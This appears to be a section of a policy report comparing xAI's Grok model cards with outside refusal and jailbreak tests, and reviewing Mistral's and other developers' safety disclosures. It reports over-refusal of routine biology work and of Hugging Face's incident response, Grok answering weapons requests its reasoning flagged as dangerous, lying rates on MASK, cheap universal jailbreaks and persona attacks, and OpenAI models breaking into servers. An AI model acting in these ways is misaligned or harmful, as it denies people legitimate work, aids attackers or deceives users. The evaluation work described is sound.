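Grok 4.5 got 90.9% of the WMDP biology questions right, so refusals can have lowered its score by about nine points at most. They could have had a much larger effect on VCT. The first version doesn't say whether safeguards were on for that test, and if they were, the 65.5% score may be well below what the model can do.

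The revision also corrected a misleading comparison of hacking ability. In the first version, xAI reported CyberGym scores of 80.4% for Grok 4.5 and 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with a footnote explaining that Anthropic's models had refused to attempt any of the tasks. xAI had introduced the test as a pure measure of ability and switched off its own model's safeguards, but had left Anthropic's on. In the revision, xAI took the other models' scores from their developers' system cards, using results without safeguards where it could. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose to 78.1%. With three more models on the chart, Grok 4.5 fell from first of three to third of six.

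This is the clearest example in these cards of a refusal looking like inability. xAI deserves credit for fixing the comparison, since doing so made its own model look less impressive.

The revision introduced at least one new mistake. DeepSearchQA tests whether a model can answer questions that require several searches, and RelBench tests predictions from databases. In the first version, Grok 4.5 scored 85.3% on DeepSearchQA and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8%. The revision lists 38.4% and 40.7% instead, which are their RelBench scores. This was almost certainly a pasting error, because the August card for Grok 4.6 restores the original figures.

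The search test is unrelated to weapons, but the mistake is evidence that xAI did not check the card carefully. The card is also xAI's only published evidence for its claim that the model is below the threshold, and a similar error in the VCT score would be much harder for an outsider to notice.

By August xAI had started to list its changes. The 17 August revision of the Grok 4.6 card begins with a changelog listing four tests whose results xAI had corrected, including MASK and an internal hacking test. It doesn't give the old figures. One entry is just "LAB", which could refer to a test of legal work or one of laboratory biology, as both appear in the card under similar names.

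### From MASK to MASK-Rectified

Dishonesty on MASK was 27% for Grok 4.20 in April and 0.67% for Grok 4.5 in July. A change in scoring may explain most of the drop.

In the July and August cards, xAI uses a version of MASK it calls MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. There is a reasonable case for this change. Many MASK questions, like the one about the zoo, put the model in a role, and one commenter on Stein-Perlman's article objected that models know they are not zoo employees. If a model plays along with what it takes to be a game, its answer is weak evidence that it would deceive a real user.

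But this change can only lower the rate, because it removes answers from the list of lies and adds none. It also depends heavily on who decides what counts as obvious role-playing, which xAI doesn't explain. A business could give Grok the same job in earnest, and a tourist who asked about woolly mammoths would get the same false answer. xAI could have shown how much of the improvement came from the model itself by publishing at least one model's score under both methods.

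The April figure has a similar but smaller problem. xAI says it used "a modified version" of MASK for Grok 4.20 but doesn't explain the modification. It lists the result beside Grok 4's old figure of 43%, and the two are not comparable if the old figure comes from the unmodified test.

The switch also ended any practical use of the limit on lying. The MASK result was a condition of release under the framework in force until the end of June. Weeks later, in the Grok 4.5 card, xAI described it as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

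### What improved by Grok 4.6

The Grok 4.6 card is the best xAI has published on hacking and biology. It states that the tests of hacking ability ran without safeguards, and it reports refusals separately. The ability tests are CyberGym and CVE-Bench, in which an agent tries to exploit real flaws in web applications. Grok 4.6 scored 39.8% on CVE-Bench, up from 35.2% for Grok 4.5.

xAI has also begun to cover radiological and nuclear weapons, which it didn't test for at all with Grok 4. Scale AI, an outside company, ran a public set of dangerous requests on these subjects, and Grok 4.6 refused 97.9% of them. This is a result about safeguards, and the card has no test of what the model knows about either kind of weapon.

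Grok 4.6 did better than Grok 4.5 on some safeguard tests and worse on others, and xAI reported both:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance under standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Compliance on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Refusal of dangerous biology requests | 97.9% | 100% |
| Refusal of the most severe dual-use biology questions | 83.3% | 90.7% |
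| Dishonesty on MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Failure to handle self-harm conversations safely | 0.50% | 0.84% |

The StrongREJECT result is the most useful of these. Compliance more than doubled there, while it nearly disappeared on xAI's own set of jailbreaks. Perhaps xAI had trained the model against attacks like those in its own set, and the training didn't carry over to others. xAI published both results, though it could have left out the unfavorable one.

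The two rows on biology cover different kinds of request. Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in a set that xAI built to test whether the model recognises bad intentions. It answered about one in eleven of the most severe dual-use questions, which xAI calls non-malicious but potentially useful for building a weapon. A careful attacker would ask questions of that kind. xAI's old limit allowed answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. xAI doesn't say how the restricted questions relate to the dual-use ones, so this result doesn't prove that Grok 4.6 would have exceeded the limit, but the limit would have been useful to keep.

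The dual-use test also casts some doubt on xAI's claim that it ran the biology chapter's tests without safeguards unless otherwise stated. The card states no exception for this test, yet the model refused 90.7% of the questions. Either the safeguards were on and the card doesn't mention it, or the model refuses that often even with the production safeguards off. In the second case, refusals may have lowered its VCT score too.

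xAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 to test its hacking ability, and reports that they "corroborated" its own results. This access is valuable, but the model card doesn't name or quote the evaluators or describe what they tested. It does name the outside companies it credits for scores on office work, legal work and computer-aided design. The acknowledgements list 14 organisations, but it's unclear whether any of them did the hacking tests.

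xAI has stopped reporting some tests. The July and August cards have no AgentHarm result, though compliance on it had just doubled to 30%. They also have no automated audit and no test of manipulation, which the June framework names as one of its four main risks. BioLP-bench, on which Grok 4 beat human experts, last appeared in November 2025. xAI had good reason to replace CyBench with CyberGym, but running both once would have helped readers compare the new models with the old.

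xAI now publishes results on automated AI research too, but it presents them as a selling point. On an internal set of 29 tasks from its engineers' daily work, such as auditing training data and debugging training systems, Grok 4.6 scored 61.1% and Claude Opus 5 scored 52.6%. In another exercise, an early version spent five hours trying to make its own software run faster. It worked through 297 possible changes, and xAI put three of the resulting improvements into its live service, for gains of 1.5% and 3.1% on two measures of speed. Those are small gains, far short of Amazon's threshold for this risk. xAI expects models that help with their own training to speed up further progress and welcomes the prospect. It gives no level at which this ability would call for extra precautions.

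## July 2025 to late 2026: outside tests of whether Grok refuses weapons requests

Outsiders have tested most major versions of Grok since July 2025 and have usually found it more likely to answer dangerous requests than xAI's own figures suggest. In some of the same tests, later versions were better than leading rivals at telling hazardous biology from ordinary research. The results vary so much partly because plain questions, hazards hidden in data files and jailbreaks each test different safeguards.

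### An anonymous test in the first week

The day after xAI released Grok 4, an anonymous user of the forum LessWrong began two days of testing. The post, *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, describes requests about chemical weapons, nuclear weapons, growing a dangerous bacterium, making an illegal drug, extremist propaganda and suicide. Grok 4 gave some help in every category, often at length. The tester used no role-play, gradual escalation or elaborate jailbreak. In several cases the visible summary of Grok's reasoning described the request as dangerous or illegal, but Grok still answered.

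The tester didn't report how many requests Grok refused, try the same requests on other models, or have a specialist check the answers. The post leaves out malicious code, child safety and advanced biological weapons. The tester still concluded that nothing would reasonably stop Grok from helping with advanced biological weapons, which goes further than the evidence. The tester also described the nuclear answer as not very actionable. The test is good evidence that Grok 4 lacked basic refusals in its first days, but it can't show whether the answers would have helped anyone build a weapon.

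On 15 July the tester added that xAI had introduced simple keyword filters for chemical, biological and self-harm requests, but that these stopped none of the methods in the post. A day later, after speaking briefly with a member of xAI's safety staff, the tester had seen no further changes. Five weeks later, xAI published its model card, which reported near-zero answer rates for a version of Grok with stronger instructions.

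### Whether refusals matter

One commenter objected that the post confused existential risk, the danger that AI kills or disempowers everyone, with "brand safety". The commenter argued that this danger depends mainly on how capable a system is, and that training a system to withhold ugly answers does not make its successors safer. The tester mostly agreed, and considered easy access to self-harm instructions the most serious problem for now.

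Another commenter agreed that capability matters more but thought Grok's answers showed that xAI was negligent compared with other developers. The first commenter replied that a company isn't negligent for ignoring "safety theater". That defence became harder to make in August, when xAI argued that safeguards, rather than a lack of ability, kept the risk from Grok 4 low. As a later comment pointed out, if those safeguards didn't work, xAI had failed at a basic safety measure it had attempted.

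The objection has some force for instructions that anyone can find in a library, but less for a model that does part of the work. An early version of *ABC-Bench* ranked Grok 3 first, averaging 53%, compared with 24% for biologists who could program. Grok 3 outperformed 54% of the experts at getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening. These results measure capability rather than refusal, but they suggest that by early 2025 a Grok model could offer more than a copy of public information.

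### Low scores without a system prompt

Grok 4 did poorly in larger-scale testing on Stanford University's public safety benchmarks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists its score as 0.40 out of 1 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that includes some about weapons. GPT-5 scored 0.98 and DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.47. This result is consistent with Boaz Barak's complaint in July that even R1 resisted some requests more than Grok 4 did.

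Grok 4's score depended heavily on the questions asked. It scored 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests, another set in the same collection. On AIR-Bench, a third set, it scored 0.40, the lowest of eight developers' models, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). AIR-Bench draws its questions from company policies and government regulations, and most of its categories have little to do with weapons, so the low score may partly reflect answers that xAI is willing to let Grok give.

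xAI relied heavily on the system prompt for refusals, which probably explains much of the gap between HarmBench and the 0.00 answer rate that xAI reported for the same model. SplxAI's *Grok 4 Security Testing* supports this explanation. It found Grok 4 very easy to jailbreak, but the model's safety score reached 98.81% with a basic system prompt. (SplxAI sells a tool for strengthening these prompts, and reports 100% with it.) If Stanford's testers sent their questions without safety instructions, they tested the model without one of its main safeguards. An API customer who writes a careless system prompt could end up with something close to that model.

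### Plain questions about biology

The most informative tests of plain requests come from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped xAI write its restricted questions in 2025. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) uses 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. A model open to the general public should refuse 398 of these: 249 on the most dangerous topics, and 149 on research that verified scientists may need but others could misuse. It should answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, although some are borderline.

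The researchers put each prompt to each model ten times, without jailbreaks or tools. They then used votes from three AI models to decide whether each answer contained what the user had asked for. An answer with a warning attached still counted as an answer, and the grading didn't cover accuracy.

In May 2026 Grok 4.20 refused 80.2% of the prompts it should have refused. The best Claude model refused 96.4%, but Grok refused more than every OpenAI and Google model in the study. It also answered at least 95% of the harmless prompts. When the test was repeated on 2 July, Grok 4.20 refused 68.0% of the prompts it should have refused.

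xAI's framework at the time of the May test allowed a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. The BioTIER result doesn't prove that Grok 4.20 broke that limit, because the two sets of questions differ. Grok answered about 127 of the 398 prompts in July, and in principle all of those could have been among the 149 on dual-use research. But Marshall and colleagues found that the change between the two dates was spread broadly across topics in both groups, so Grok had probably become readier to answer some of the most dangerous prompts too.

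SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that refusals by a newer model, Grok 4.7, also fell that autumn, from 88.5% of the dangerous prompts in early October to about 80% a month later. SecureBio traced the drop to the filters around the model, which blocked less often. Grok also answered slightly more of the harmless prompts, so xAI may have loosened the filters to help legitimate users. A company can make such a change without issuing a new model card.

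A separate benchmark gave Grok 4.20 its best result. appliedscientific's *RefusalBench* ranks it first for distinguishing between levels of biological risk:

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Borderline prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 91% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |

The ranking uses Youden's J, a score that rises when a model refuses dangerous prompts and falls when it refuses harmless ones. Grok scored 0.97, Gemini 0.92 and Claude 0.68. Gemini scored high despite refusing only 17% of the dual-use prompts. Someone mainly worried about weapons might still prefer Claude, which refused every dual-use prompt, though it also refused a third of the harmless ones. Similarly, a filter rejected the LessWrong post when the forum's moderators used OpenAI's API to check it for spam.

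### Hazards hidden in the data

A careful attacker wouldn't openly ask for help with a weapon. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents notice a danger that isn't stated in the written request. Fourteen specialists wrote 46 fictional "red-team" tasks that resemble ordinary research but hide a hazard in the attached data. In one, a user asks for help producing a protein, and only the sequence file shows that it is a toxin. The specialists also wrote 61 routine tasks based on published studies, such as designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin, which are useful for making antivenom. Each agent attempted every task three times.

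The first results, in July 2026, were poor for nearly everyone. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on the disguised hazards and from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from filters that blocked a request before the model could examine the data, and the pattern suggests that alarming words triggered them. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most tasks of both kinds. GPT-5.5 refused about 13% of the hazardous tasks and 44% of the routine ones. In the same study, which included Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.20, Grok also refused about 13% of the hazardous tasks.

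Grok 4.6 did much better. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that the model refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. LatchBio, a San Francisco company that built the benchmark with American Wetware, ran the test and confirms that no other model it tested exceeded 50% on both.

An agent that refused half of all tasks at random would score 50% on each measure. Exceeding 50% on both therefore takes some ability to tell the two kinds of task apart, which most of the earlier agents lacked, but it is a low standard for a safeguard. Grok 4.6 failed to refuse about two in five of the disguised hazards. The set also has only 46 tasks. If they are a fair sample of the ways to hide a hazard, Grok's true refusal rate could be between about 45% and 73%.

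LatchBio found that the model itself made nearly all the refusals by reasoning about the purpose of the work. For example, it recognised a mislabelled virus, and it helped to neutralise toxins but not to redesign them. This is encouraging because a keyword filter can't catch requests that contain no suspicious words.

Neither company says who arranged or paid for the test. xAI calls the analysis independent and LatchBio a third-party evaluator. The two companies published on the same day, and xAI linked to LatchBio's post, so they evidently coordinated the announcement. LatchBio says it tested earlier versions of Grok 4.6, which did significantly worse, but it doesn't give their scores. xAI had released the model less than three weeks before. It may have used LatchBio's early results to improve Grok. That would be a sensible use of an outside tester, but it would make the final score less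 independent.

The benchmark's makers also wanted models to refuse less. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describes his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering as "one of frustration". The headline score averages success on both kinds of task, which fits xAI's stated view that needless refusals are as serious a risk as helping an attacker. xAI argues that such refusals could slow outbreak detection. That may be right for biology in general, but a successful attack can't be undone, whereas a refused researcher can often rephrase the request or use another tool.

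### Jailbreaks and FORTRESS

The worst result for a recent Grok model came from a test of how much it costs to defeat a model's safeguards. In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI tried several hundred thousand prompts, built from known jailbreak techniques, on four leading models. It was looking for "universal" jailbreaks, reusable attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 had the weakest safeguards of the four. An attacker could spend an estimated $58 to develop a universal jailbreak for it that worked in every subject tested, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks. One for Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

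xAI's own card for Grok 4.5 gives a compliance rate of 0.73% under standard jailbreaks. Both results can be correct, because xAI reports an average over a set of attacks and FAR.AI searched for the best one. FAR.AI's prices assume that the attacker has its tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as estimates of what a real attack would cost. Its announcement also gives no measure of how accurate or useful the harmful answers were.

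FORTRESS, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, checks usefulness more closely. Specialists wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful prompt to establish whether an answer gives practical help. Of the 500 public prompts, 180 concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or explosives (*FORTRESS*, 2025). The paper's ranking of 26 models includes no Grok model. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a Korean-English follow-up by Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, also does not list Grok among the frontier models tested.

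One published Grok result probably comes from FORTRESS. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI says Scale AI found a 97.9% refusal rate on public requests about radiological and nuclear weapons. FORTRESS has 47 public prompts on those subjects, and 46 refusals out of 47 would be 97.9%. With so few prompts, the true rate could be as low as about 89%. The prompts had also been public for a year by then, so a developer could have trained a model to refuse them. Scale AI keeps a private set for that reason.

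### Why xAI's figures look better

The table sets xAI's results beside the outside results for the same models.

| Model | xAI's result | Outside result | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Answered 0.00 of harmful requests | Scored 0.40 out of 1 on HarmBench | Probably the system prompt |
| Grok 4.20 | Filter stops almost all direct requests on restricted topics | Refused 80.2%, then 68.0%, of BioTIER's dangerous prompts | Which topics count as dangerous, and the date |
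| Grok 4.5 | Complied with 0.73% under standard jailbreaks | Universal jailbreak for an estimated $58 | Average attack or best attack |
| Grok 4.6 | Refused 100% of dangerous biology requests | Refused 59.2% of disguised hazardous tasks | Whether the user's intent is visible |

Whether a tester used the app or the API seems to matter less. The anonymous tester in July 2025 apparently used the subscription app, but xAI later reported near-zero answer rates for both the app and the API. The instructions and filters that xAI added in between are a likelier explanation for the difference, though the tester may also have picked requests that Grok handled unusually badly.

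Differences between the tests explain some of the remaining gap. xAI's main refusal test uses requests with clear criminal intent, while SecureBio varied the tone and framing of its prompts and included questions set in a plausible research project. A model trained to detect stated criminal intent will do well on xAI's test and worse on SecureBio's.

### Adoption by US agencies

US agencies bought Grok before most of these results existed. In September 2025, two months after xAI won its Pentagon contract, the General Services Administration (GSA) made Grok available to every federal agency for 18 months at $0.42 per agency (GSA, 2025). GSA had built its own process for testing models from xAI and other companies. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that GSA measured how well the models withstand attacks and whether they spread hate speech, and that a new safety team would evaluate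 them for different tasks. GSA doesn't appear to have published any results on whether Grok refuses weapons requests.

Senator Elizabeth Warren had questioned the Pentagon contract on 10 September. She warned that Grok, which had produced misinformation and antisemitic language, could harm the department's strategic decisions, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Warren Questions Pentagon's Use of Musk's Grok AI*. In February 2026 the Pentagon nevertheless agreed to let xAI put Grok on classified systems. Officials at several agencies had raised concerns about its safety and reliability in the preceding months, according to GigaLaw's *Federal Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Senator Warren's office (2026) names two of those agencies as the National Security Agency and the General Services Administration, which had itself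 offered Grok to the whole government.

Warren wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, again in March. In *Letter to Hegseth re Grok in Classified Systems*, she cited reports that xAI may not have given Grok adequate safeguards, and asked how the department planned to reduce the risks. She also requested a copy of the department's agreement with xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI’s Grok Poses Serious Risks to Military, Warren Tells Hegseth* (2026).

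Her concern about leaks is probably more relevant to classified work than a test of weapons refusals. Military staff may have legitimate reasons to ask about chemical weapons, and the department vets the people who use its classified systems. A low price to jailbreak Grok matters more for the public versions, which anyone can try, though resistance to attack matters in both settings. If the officials who warned about Grok had test results to support their warnings, those results don't appear to be public.

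## 2025 and 2026: what Mistral and other developers still left out

Outsiders who doubt xAI's figures can at least compare them with their own results. Mistral gave no such figures when it announced its main 2025 model. It disclosed more in October 2026, when it published hacking scores and a refusal rate for Mistral Large 4. In the same announcement, it warned that the model might help people carry out real attacks and released the weights.

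### Ten zeros for Mistral Medium 3

Mistral released Medium 3 on 7 May 2025, according to its *Changelog*, the day before Enkrypt AI published its tests of two older Mistral models. Stanford researchers used Medium 3 to assess Mistral in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers found that companies tend to publish some results on their models' risks but disclose less about their methods and the role of outsiders. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index, including Amazon, scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

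The index asks a series of questions about disclosure, each worth one point or none. Mistral got no points on ten questions about risk in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*. Among other things, it had not disclosed:

- which risks it considered
- any results of risk tests
- whether outsiders tested the model before release
- what it did after the main training to reduce the risks, and how well that worked
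- what level of risk would have stopped the release

A zero means the developer didn't disclose something, not that it failed to do it. On seven of the ten questions, a developer can earn the point by admitting that it did nothing, for example by saying that no outside group tested the model or that it has no risk thresholds. If Mistral had done nothing on all seven, it would have scored seven more points by saying so in a short statement.

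A developer could also get full marks without writing a dangerous capability report. Stanford CRFM's sample answer on risk results lists success rates for attempts to bypass a model's refusals, including 0.12 for requests about designing biological weapons. A developer could publish such a list without testing how well its model answers questions about viruses.

### Large 3 and Medium 3.5

Mistral (2025) announced Large 3 on 2 December 2025, described it as its most capable model so far, and let anyone download the weights. The announcement covers the model's performance on general prompts, images and conversation in many languages. It reports no results on CBRN weapons, hacking or autonomy and no tests of safeguards, and it doesn't explain why Mistral considered the release safe. It refers customers to technical documentation on Mistral's "AI Governance Hub".

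Mistral offers downloadable documentation for Large 3 on its legal site, where it classifies the model as a "General Purpose AI Model" and does not mention systemic risk. If this is Mistral's view of the model's legal status, the company would not have owed the EU's AI Office a Model Report for it.

That classification may be correct. Large 3 uses 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters at a time, so by the usual rule of thumb Mistral would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. Mistral used 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which would have needed roughly three to six months to perform that many operations at 20% to 40% of their advertised speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The announcement doesn't include the number of tokens or the length of training.

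Mistral released Medium 3.5, also with open weights, on 28 April 2026. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' legal documents, covers price, licence and access, but no risk tests. The summary is weaker evidence than the Large 3 announcement, because a summary of legal terms could easily omit test results. In one outside test, *Hannibal Mistral*, both models failed to refuse harmful requests once the tester gave them a simple persona to play, although the newer Mistral models had become a little more resistant by default.

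### Hacking scores for Large 4

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). This time Mistral published evidence of a dangerous ability, though it presented the results as a reason to buy the model. Mistral AI reports that the preview version solved 93% of CyBench's 40 challenges, or about 37. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had solved four without guidance.

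On another test, in which a model reproduces a real software flaw and then repairs it, Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model. Mistral explains that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. The ranking therefore doesn't show that Large 4 is better at hacking than they are. xAI had made a similar comparison in its first Grok 4.5 card and later corrected it.

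Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". Mistral's own chart doesn't support the claim about cyber. It shows Large 4 at 51% on an independent index of how well models find, reproduce and fix flaws, behind two Chinese open-weight models at 56% and 57%.

Mistral also reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, averaged over the relevant prompts in three public benchmarks. One of these is *AgentHarm*, on which Mistral Large 2 refused only 1.1% of all requests in 2024. This is a big improvement, even though the two figures cover different sets of prompts. But the new figure is probably little evidence of how the model responds to careful attackers, since a person who wants to exploit a flaw can claim to be fixing it, and Mistral advertises the model's willingness to help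 fix flaws.

### A warning published with the weights

Mistral watched how people used the preview for hacking-related work. The model refused to attack live targets whose inner workings the user couldn't see, but Mistral saw "a potential for uplift to conduct real attacks", according to the copy of its announcement in Releasebot's *Mistral Release Notes*. In response, it changed the model's guardrails and promised further updates in the coming months.

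Those updates can protect Mistral's hosted service but not the copies people have already downloaded, which the licence allows them to retrain. Mistral may have judged that the benefit to defenders was worth the risk, or that attackers already had equally good Chinese models. Either could be a reasonable basis for releasing the weights, but Mistral made neither argument in the announcement. Mensch said in 2024 that he saw no risk in open-sourcing models, but by October 2026 his company had described a risk.

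Mistral is more careful with a special version of Large 4 for advanced security work, including penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). It vets the companies that use this version and limits them by contract to systems they own or have permission to test. Mistral therefore seems to think some level of hacking ability is too dangerous to release openly. That is in effect a capability threshold, but Mistral hasn't published what that level is.

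Before releasing the weights, Mistral had security companies, vetted partners and state authorities red-team a version of the model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". This was a sound way to test, because ordinary safeguards could have hidden what the model can do. The announcement includes praise from the consultancy Booz Allen, which found that Large 4 matched other leading models at detecting vulnerabilities in source code. The announcement doesn't describe what the state authorities found, and it has no results on CBRN weapons or autonomy. Mistral said a full technical report was "coming soon".

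Large 4 is more likely than Large 3 to count as a systemic-risk model. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips, which would have needed one to two months to reach 10^25 operations on the same assumptions. If Large 4 passed that threshold, Mistral had to give the AI Office a Model Report, though not necessarily publish a summary. Mistral doesn't appear to have published a summary or the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral the lowest overall score of nine developers in its summer 2026 index.

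### Mistral's case for leaving safety to its customers

In 2023 Mensch argued that whoever builds an application should make it safe. Mistral's case for open models now rests more on the danger of depending on someone else's service. Nobody can cut off access to a model that customers have already downloaded. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare worry about losing access to closed models. They had seen this happen in June 2026, when a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks.

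Stock also argued that defenders need a model that won't refuse their requests. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with two of Anthropic's models, but these refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open-weight Chinese model. This is good evidence for Mistral's position, because a refusal during a break-in can do real damage.

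Mistral also gives customers tools for adding their own safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) describes a model that scores text and images against rules the customer writes in plain language. There is some evidence that safeguards outside the model can work. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* rates an older Mistral model, with a filter on its answers, "Very Good", the second-highest of five grades, in a French-language safety test that includes questions about weapons.

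Mensch applies similar reasoning to AI agents. In a September 2026 interview, he said that companies need systems to contain agents and that Mistral supplies its business customers with monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He also called the American safety debate a cover for "the negligence of some of our competitors". He had some grounds for the complaint, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real systems that summer.

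None of this justifies withholding test results, because a bank that has to choose its own filters needs to know what the model can do without them. Microsoft's *Mistral Large 24.11*, the catalogue page for the same older model, says under its headings for safety techniques, safety evaluations and known limitations that the provider "has not supplied this information". For Large 3, NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* tells businesses to do additional testing before deployment and lists the model's training and testing data as "Undisclosed". Customers can test the model themselves, but few have the virologists or security specialists to do it well, and hundreds would be repeating work that Mistral could do once.

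The argument from defence also applies only to hacking. Security staff often have to reproduce an attack to stop it, but most businesses have no comparable need for help with pathogens. Mistral could publish virology results, and remove dangerous biology from the training data if necessary, without making the model less useful to a bank's security team.

Mensch told a French commission of inquiry that Mistral's models could find the same vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*. He was arguing that the French army shouldn't become dependent on an American model. If he was right, Mistral had even more reason to publish careful hacking tests.

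### Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere

Other developers have safety frameworks but differ widely in what they put in them. In December 2025, METR compared twelve frameworks by checking each for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for stopping a release. The counts in this table come from that comparison.

| Developer | Elements present | Elements missing | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
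| Microsoft | 9 | None | CBRN, hacking, autonomy |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development | CBRN, hacking, AI research |
| xAI | 6 | Halting development, full testing of abilities, timing of tests | Misuse (including CBRN and hacking), loss of control |
| Nvidia | 5 | Thresholds, halting deployment, full testing of abilities, timing of tests | CBRN, hacking, manipulation, discrimination |
| Cohere | 4 | Thresholds, halting development or deployment, full testing of abilities, timing of tests | Malware, child exploitation, discrimination, insecure code |
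| Mistral | No published framework | | |

A company can get a high count by writing a thorough policy, even if it hasn't tested a particular model or published the results. Amazon has eight of the nine elements, but it announced Ergo without any results on weapons or hacking.

Microsoft's framework, the most detailed of the three new cases, sorts models into four levels of CBRN risk. A model is medium risk if it gives some help to someone with a doctorate in a relevant field who wants to develop a known threat, and high risk if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general science education. These levels are more useful than Amazon's single threshold because a company can respond as a model gets more dangerous instead of waiting for it to cross a high threshold.

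Microsoft's definition of the low risk level has a flaw. A model qualifies if it "does not respond to queries" about CBRN attacks or gives only public information, so a model that knows a great deal about pathogens but refuses to discuss them could count as low-risk until someone gets past the refusals. Microsoft does commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, which should prevent this mistake if testers follow that commitment.

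Nvidia also develops models, and its framework names CBRN weapons and hacking among the possible risks. But its risk categories depend on a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy, and intended use is a poor guide to the risk from a model that anyone can download. xAI had the same problem when it excused Grok Code Fast 1's high rate of lying by saying that people would use the model mainly for programming.

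Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, leaves CBRN weapons out of its framework. It concentrates on harms that its customers are more likely to meet, such as insecure code or illegal discrimination. These priorities are sensible for a company selling office software, but they are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to set thresholds for severe risks. Readers can't tell from the framework whether Cohere found its models' knowledge of biology harmless or never assessed it.

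### Three reasons for a missing result

A test result can be missing for three reasons. If the developer never ran the test, nobody knows the result, and the remedy is to run it. If the developer ran the test but kept the result to itself, it could usually publish a safe summary with little effort. If it gave the result only to a regulator, officials can act on it, but customers still have to choose a model without it.

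Outsiders can sometimes tell which of the three cases applies, because a company may say that it didn't run a test, or describe a test without giving its results. If the company says nothing about a test, any of the three is possible.

| Missing evidence | Most likely explanation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 on radiological and nuclear weapons | Not tested | xAI's statement in the card |
| Outside groups' CBRN results for Amazon's first Nova models | Tested but not published | Amazon described the tests |
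| Outside evaluators' detailed findings on Grok 4.6's hacking ability | Tested but not published | xAI gave only its own summary |
| State authorities' findings on Mistral Large 4 | Probably tested but not published | Mistral described the red-teaming |
| Mistral Large 4 on CBRN weapons and autonomy | Unknown | No mention in the weights announcement |
| Amazon's Ergo on CBRN weapons and hacking | Unknown | No results in the announcement |
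| Cohere's models on CBRN weapons | Possibly not tested | The framework doesn't cover them |

Microsoft and Nvidia aren't in the table because their frameworks describe which risks they consider, not what they found in any one model.

No developer clearly belongs in the third group, "given only to a regulator". Mistral, Amazon and xAI all signed the Code's safety chapter, so the AI Office may hold detailed reports on some of their models. The state authorities that tested Large 4 may also know more than the public. But Mistral didn't name them, and giving a national agency access to a model is different from sending the AI Office a Model Report.

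A developer has little incentive to say whether it tested for a particular risk. When xAI admitted that it hadn't tested Grok 4 for radiological or nuclear risks, it gave critics something definite to object to. A company that says nothing avoids that, even if it has tested less. The transparency index slightly offsets this by giving a point for some admissions, but Mistral made no such admission for Medium 3.

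## How far public benchmarks can stand in for missing risk tests

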